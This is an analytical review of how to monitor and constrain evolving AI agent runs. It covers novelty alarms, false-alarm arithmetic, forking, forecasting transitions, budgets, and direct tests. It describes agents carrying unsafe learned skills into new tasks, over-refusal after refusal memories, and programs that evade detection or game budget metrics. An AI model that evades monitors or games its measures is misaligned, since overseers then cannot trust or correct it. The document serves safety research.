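Unsafe procedures can also persist because they are part of useful ones. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) alternated malicious and harmless tasks while agents saved skills, then tested the agents on new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new tasks. Because the researchers planted the malicious tasks, the results are evidence that unsafe skills can persist, not that agents misbehave spontaneously. A persistence filter would retain an unsafe skill that agents kept reusing, just as useless instructions can spread in Avida when they share a genome with useful ones.

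### Objections to the warning

Sheth and colleagues discuss three opposing views, one of which is that interacting agents may develop cooperative norms without outside control. Lai and colleagues found that their group resisted toxic behaviour better than individual agents did. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in long, weakly constrained runs, where groups can also amplify failures. This is a strong reply to evidence from ten agents, but it does not show that self-regulation will fail, and many demonstrations of harm are also small and controlled.

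Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, go further and argue that a closed society of agents that keeps retraining on its own output must lose safety. They show that its information about human safety standards cannot increase without outside correction:

I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t),

where π* is the human standard and Θ_t is the state of the agents. This inequality allows the information to stay constant, so the claim of inevitable decline needs a further step. Wang and colleagues argue that each finite sample omits some safe behaviour, which later training then fails to maintain. The argument does not contradict Lai and colleagues, whose agents did not retrain. Among the failures it describes are repetitive loops, in which novelty falls as the system gets worse.

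Others see open-ended search as an aid to safety because it can generate varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses before release. Sheth and colleagues call this an important positive case but reply that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict. Their reply is a good reason to analyze safety, but it does not show that the risks outweigh the benefits. It is weakest when the search runs in isolation and produces only test cases, because novelty is then useful and most of its possible harm is contained.

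Sceptics about enforcement argue that constraints on open-ended systems may not work, or may be so strict that they remove the systems' benefits. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions. This answers the concern about strictness but not the concern that constraints may not work.

The experiments are better evidence, at least about present agents. Zhang and colleagues found that checking each action before execution reduced unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points and preserved some of the gains on harmless tasks. Mao and colleagues reduced the harm carried into new tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent by checking skills when agents saved and retrieved them. The sceptics are partly right about the drawbacks, however, because Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful requests made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless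 ones. All these agents worked on assigned tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about constraints on a run that generates its own goals.

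## How an alarm for an evolving AI run would work

The safeguards that reduced unsafe behaviour in the experiments of 2026 checked single actions or skills. An alarm would monitor a whole run and signal when the operator should stop and look. The most direct proposals for one are still untested. Sheth and colleagues list monitoring and limits among their research directions and write that these "do not constitute complete solutions". In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues called the safety of open-ended search "relatively unstudied" and proposed experiments but did not run any. An operator who wants an alarm today would have to assemble it from parts developed for other purposes.

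### Six decisions before the run starts

Suppose an operator evolves programs that sort files and worries about side effects such as deleted backups. At regular intervals, the run saves a checkpoint, which is a copy the operator can inspect and restart from.

| Decision | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Scope | programs may read and move files in one folder, but may not delete files or use the network |
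| Measures | novelty of each program, and the share of the population that uses each method |
| Baseline | 30 earlier runs with the same settings |
| Threshold | the highest value in any baseline run |
| Interval | one check for every 100 new programs |
| Response | pause, inspect, and roll back if a program is out of scope |

The scope has to be defined in terms of things a log can record. An alarm can use the rule "never delete a file" because the computer can record every deletion, but it can't use "sort files without causing harm". The novelty and activity measures are for behaviour that the operator didn't think to forbid.

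Baseline runs show how much the measures vary when nothing is wrong. Dolson and colleagues ran each combination of settings in Avida 30 times, and an operator could reasonably do the same. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest novelty score from all 30 baseline runs, a new run of the same kind has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding it, which is a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent per run. A threshold for single checkpoints needs more care because each checkpoint can raise a false alarm. If 5 per cent of normal checkpoints exceed the threshold, a run with 100 independent checkpoints has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

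The operator also has to inspect the baseline runs, because if some of them already delete backups, deletion will look normal. A baseline applies only to one language model, one set of instructions and one population size, so switching to a new model requires another 30 runs. Nobody appears to have published activity statistics for a population of language-model agents, so the operator cannot use a published baseline.

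A run that is supposed to keep producing novelty moves further from its baseline even when all goes well, so an alarm with a fixed threshold may end up sounding all the time. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that learn alongside the run and adjust their own thresholds. This would reduce needless alarms but could hide slow change. Suppose the alarm sounds only when novelty is 10 per cent above the previous week's level. A run whose novelty grows by 5 per cent a week will never set it off, although its novelty will be more than 12 times as high after a year. It is safer to raise the threshold only after a person has inspected the run.

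The operator should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, since someone who is pleased with a run's scores has a motive to explain the alarm away. Rolling back a run restores its programs but doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, such as a deleted backup. The run should therefore take place in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), which Sheth and colleagues also recommend while oversight methods mature. A restarted run may also evolve the same behaviour again, because the incentives that produced it remain.

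### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints, and five of them contain an out-of-scope program. The alarm sounds at 90 per cent of these five and at 5 per cent of the others. (Both rates are invented for the example.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Within scope | 49.75 | 945.25 | 995 |
| Total | 54.25 | 945.75 | 1,000 |

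On average, about 4.5 of 54 alarms are true, or one in twelve. False alarms outnumber true ones because checkpoints within scope are 199 times as common as those outside it. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.45 per cent.

This is more tolerable than it sounds, because if an inspection takes two hours, investigating 54 alarms takes 108 hours, while inspecting every checkpoint would take 2,000. Misses are a greater worry. If detections are independent, the chance of missing at least one of the five out-of-scope checkpoints is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent.

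A second alarm can reduce the workload. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the operator inspects a checkpoint only when both alarms sound. This leaves about 4 true alarms and 2.5 false ones, but the chance of detecting all five cases drops to 35 per cent. These figures assume that the two alarms make unrelated errors, which is unlikely if both use the same embeddings.

Sheth and colleagues propose a similar arrangement called hierarchical oversight. Monitors that use few resources screen everything and pass suspicious cases to supervisors that are more capable or use more resources. A supervisor can dismiss false alarms but never receives the cases a monitor misses, so the monitors at the bottom should have a low threshold for passing cases on.

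### How late the alarm would be

A persistence filter delays every reading by *t* generations. In the preprint on MODES, Dolson and colleagues tried values of *t* between 500 and 4,000 generations in Avida.

In an AI run, the delay depends on how fast the run produces programs. In a population of 20 that replaces one program at a time, a generation is 20 births, so a filter of 20 generations delays readings by 400 births. The delay is less than 10 hours in a run with 1,000 births a day and 40 days in a run with 10 births a day. A run of 100 births would end before the first reading.

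The interval between checks adds to the delay. With a check every 100 births, the operator learns about a new program between 400 and 500 births after it arises. Rolling back to before the program arose then discards all the work done since.

Filtered measures would miss some harm entirely. A program that deletes backups does its damage when the evaluator first runs it. If it then scores badly, it leaves no descendants, and the filter discards it as a failed mutant. Filtered measures are therefore better suited to tracking where a run is heading, and an alarm for out-of-scope behaviour has to cover unfiltered programs too. Other measures can also lag, as high-order entropy does when the first self-copying program appears.

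### Forking a run to see where it might go

An alarm of this kind detects what has already happened. To study how predictable a search is, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running it for a fixed period, then splitting it into copies that continue independently. Each copy gets a different random seed, the number from which a computer derives its random choices. The copies share everything up to the split, so later differences between them come from chance. Similar experiments have been done with bacteria and digital organisms. The idea also resembles Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying the history of life, which he thought would be unlikely to produce human-level intelligence again.

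An operator could pause the file-sorting run, make 20 copies, and let each continue for 1,000 births in a sandbox. The average distance between the copies' programs would measure how predictable the run is. If all 20 copies end up with similar programs, the real run will probably produce something similar too.

The run's predictability does not show whether it is safe, however. All 20 copies might start deleting backups, or they might find 20 different and harmless ways to sort files. The operator therefore has to test what the copies do as well as measure how far apart they are. If 19 of the 20 delete backups, the incentives evidently favour deletion, and rolling back without changing those incentives would achieve little.

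Even if none of 20 copies goes out of scope, the real run could have up to a 14 per cent chance of doing so over the same period, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that limit below 1 per cent, the operator would need 299 copies without an incident. Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations are in effect forks, and only one of them evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Someone who followed only six of the twelve would have had an even chance of missing it.

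A run is also hard to copy exactly if its agents have memories and use outside tools. Sheth and colleagues point out that researchers would have to recreate the system's internal states and the feedback it received from its environment, and that small differences can quickly send a run in another direction. Some of the distance between copies might therefore come from copying errors.

### Forecasting an abrupt change

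Some changes come suddenly after a long quiet period. To predict them, researchers often look for growing fluctuations, which can appear when a changing outside condition pushes a system towards a tipping point. The review *Early warning signals* (2013) cautions that some systems may shift without any such signal.

The Tangled Nature model, a simulation of interacting species, appears to be one of them. Each agent in it has a genotype made of a fixed number of bits. At every step, the program picks one random agent and kills it with a fixed probability. It then picks another, which may be replaced by two copies of itself with occasional mutations. The probability of reproduction for an agent of type a is

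p(a) = e^H ÷ (1 + e^H), with H = (k ÷ N) × Σ J(a, b) n(b) − μN,

where n(b) is the number of agents of type b, N is the whole population, and J(a, b) is the effect of type b on type a, a random number between −1 and 1. The constant k sets how much these effects matter, and μ sets how much crowding hurts. A type therefore does well among types that help it, and badly when the world is full.

Populations in this model settle into a stable mix of types, stay there for many generations, and then change abruptly to a different mix. According to the review *Tangled Nature* (2018), neither the size of the population nor the numbers of each type fluctuate in a way that gives warning. Cairoli, Piovani and Jensen (2014), in *Forecasting transitions in systems with high dimensional stochastic complex dynamics*, found a signal that does. Their method has three steps:

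1. Average the number of agents of each type over 100 generations, and repeat until the average is steady. This gives the resting state n̄.
2. Write equations that replace random births, deaths and mutations with their averages. Use them to find the unstable directions, which are the combinations of types in which a small departure from the resting state would grow.
3. Measure how far the current population n(t) has moved in any of these directions.

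The result is the indicator

Q(t) = the largest value of | e^λ × ⟨n(t) − n̄, v⟩ | over all unstable directions v,

where λ is the growth rate in direction v, and the angle brackets stand for the part of the departure that lies in that direction. Suppose there are three types, and the only unstable direction is an increase in type C, with a growth rate of 0.7.

| Type | Resting state | Now | Departure |
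|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 490 | −10 |
| B | 300 | 305 | +5 |
| C | 0 | 12 | +12 |

Q is 12 × e^0.7, or about 24. The total departure is √(10² + 5² + 12²), or about 16, well within the range of up to about 150 that the researchers found normal in quiet periods. The 12 newcomers stand out in Q even though they barely change the population as a whole.

Cairoli and colleagues counted a transition as starting when the departure rose above 150 and stayed there for at least ten more generations. They examined 13,000 transitions and found that values of Q above about 10 began to appear in appreciable numbers roughly five generations beforehand. The method predicted 85 to 87 per cent of transitions. Most misses occurred when chance pushed the population out of its resting state along directions that were barely stable according to the equations.

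Piovani, Grujić and Jensen (2015), in *Transitions in systems with High-Dimensional Stochastic Complex Dynamics*, found that raising the threshold led to fewer false alarms but more missed transitions. With the threshold they used to measure lead time, the warning came two to five generations ahead in more than half of the cases. When the forecaster knew the interactions only roughly, with random errors of up to about 0.2 in J, the method still predicted around 70 per cent of transitions, with less than 20 per cent false alarms. The paper counts false alarms per transition, not per checkpoint, so the 20 per cent figure cannot replace the 5 per cent in the earlier calculation.

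An operator of an AI run could hardly use the full method, because it requires knowing how each type would affect every other, including types that do not exist yet. Piovani and colleagues used eight-bit genotypes, which allow only 256 types. No table of these effects exists for programs that a language model has yet to write.

Piovani and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler rule. It ignores rare types until one grows past a threshold, then recalculates whether the mix is still stable with that newcomer included. Their preliminary analysis suggested that this rule was about as accurate. A cruder version, which only flags newcomers that spread unusually fast, would be easy to add to most evolving AI runs. It would have to use unfiltered counts, because the filter adds a delay of 400 births, while a lead of two to five generations in a population of 20 is only 40 to 100 births.

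The alarm would still forecast takeovers rather than harm. It would go off for a faster sorting method that spreads through the population, but miss a program that deletes backups and never becomes common. The method also depends on interactions between types. If programs compete only through their scores on a fixed test, there may be no stable mix for a newcomer to upset.

### Budgets and forbidden niches

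An operator can limit what a run may do instead of waiting for an alarm. To keep artefacts simple enough for people to evaluate, Sheth and colleagues propose complexity or novelty budgets, which restrict how fast or how far artefacts may change from one to the next.

Limiting the change in each step does not limit the total change. If each new program may differ from its parent by at most 20 lines, a lineage can change 1,000 lines in 50 steps. The operator could instead measure the distance from the last version that a person inspected. The operator could also tie the budget to the reviewers' capacity, so that a run pauses whenever 20 programs are waiting for review. This would keep unreviewed programs from piling up, but it would limit the run's speed to that of its reviewers.

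Sheth and colleagues argue that this conflict is unavoidable because speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is the registry where users of the agent OpenClaw share skills. It grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of launch, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Growth clearly outpaced checks in this case, but that does not prove it always must. Better automatic tests, for instance, might make a run both faster and safer at the same level of novelty.

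A budget also depends on how the operator measures distance. Deleting the backups may take one line, which fits within any reasonable budget. Sheth and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that novelty measures include closeness to a safety limit as well as difference from the past. They would also keep some searches within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe, though a tighter restriction means the search can discover less.

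Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark to test whether a search can avoid bad regions altogether. It uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible solutions into niches and keeps the best one found for each. The search receives lists of wanted and unwanted niches, and has to find high-scoring solutions for the wanted ones without ever finding a solution for an unwanted one. It can influence the outcome only by choosing which solutions to breed from. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that relationships in meaning between niches could help to steer the search. If the niches were kinds of animal in evolved pictures, for example, a search that had to avoid wolves might do well to breed from horses more often than from dogs.

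Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a simpler version, in which a novelty search must find as many new behaviours for a robot as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. The search therefore has to predict which behaviours would crash before testing them. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 candidates would crash, and a predictor rejects 99 per cent of those. On average, two crashing candidates will get through, and the chance that none does is only 13 per cent. Preventing every crash is therefore much harder than making crashes rare, and they want to know what a search must give up to do so at a given level of confidence. Success on the benchmark would show only that a search can avoid dangers someone has listed.

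### Direct tests at each checkpoint

AI developers mostly rely on tests for particular dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how some developers specify these capabilities in advance and link the test results to decisions about development and release. The most elaborate tests simulate a threat from end to end. For biological weapons, novices might attempt a harmless version of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer would compare their success rates.

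For the file-sorting run, a simple direct test could be to place decoy backups in the folder and check whether they are still there afterwards. This would detect a deletion even if the program looked ordinary, which is a major advantage over novelty measures because harmful behaviour is often familiar. But a test on an empty disk would miss a program that deletes backups only when the disk is nearly full.

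Tests can also become too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper limits on the risk. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't do the task itself. Once a model passes, the test no longer provides a limit, and somebody has to devise a harder one. An evolving run could go from failing to passing between two checkpoints.

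| Approach | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or activity alarm | unusual changes, including some that nobody named | harm through familiar actions |
| Forecast from fast-growing newcomers | a takeover before it is complete | harmful programs that stay rare |
| Budget | large or rapid changes | small harmful edits |
| Direct test | named behaviour, whether new or familiar | behaviour that nobody named or that the test does not trigger |

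The choice of test also depends on how long each one takes. A decoy test takes seconds and can run at all 1,000 checkpoints, but a simulation with human novices cannot. An operator could run the quick tests every time and use the novelty alarm to choose which checkpoints get the slower ones. The operator should also inspect some checkpoints at random, because otherwise they would never find out how much the quick tests and the alarm miss.

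### When the measure becomes a limit

An alarm can lose its value once the operator acts on it. Suppose 100 programs in a large run destroy backups. The alarm detects the 90 that delete the files but misses the ten that overwrite them with blanks. If the operator removes the 90 and the other ten multiply to 100, the detection rate drops from 90 per cent to zero. The number of alarms drops too, so the run looks safer even though as many programs destroy backups as before. This can happen without any program intending to escape detection, because removing the detected programs selects for those the alarm misses.

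Budgets create the same pressure. A limit on the number of changed lines favours longer lines, and a limit on the size of a program favours programs that store part of their instructions in another file.

Developers of large AI models debated a similar problem in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on OpenAI's behalf for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. Developers would agree on perplexity limits and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has three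 drawbacks as a basis for limits. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that also makes models more capable. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4.5 had better perplexity than o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Second, developers could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

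The same weakness is worse in an evolving run, because selection can favor programs that exploit gaps in a measure without anyone looking for those gaps. One remedy is to keep some tests separate, like the hidden tests of Pelleriti and colleagues, so that their results never influence which programs survive. But if the operator rolls back a run because of a hidden test, that test has influenced which programs survive, so the restarted run needs a new one.
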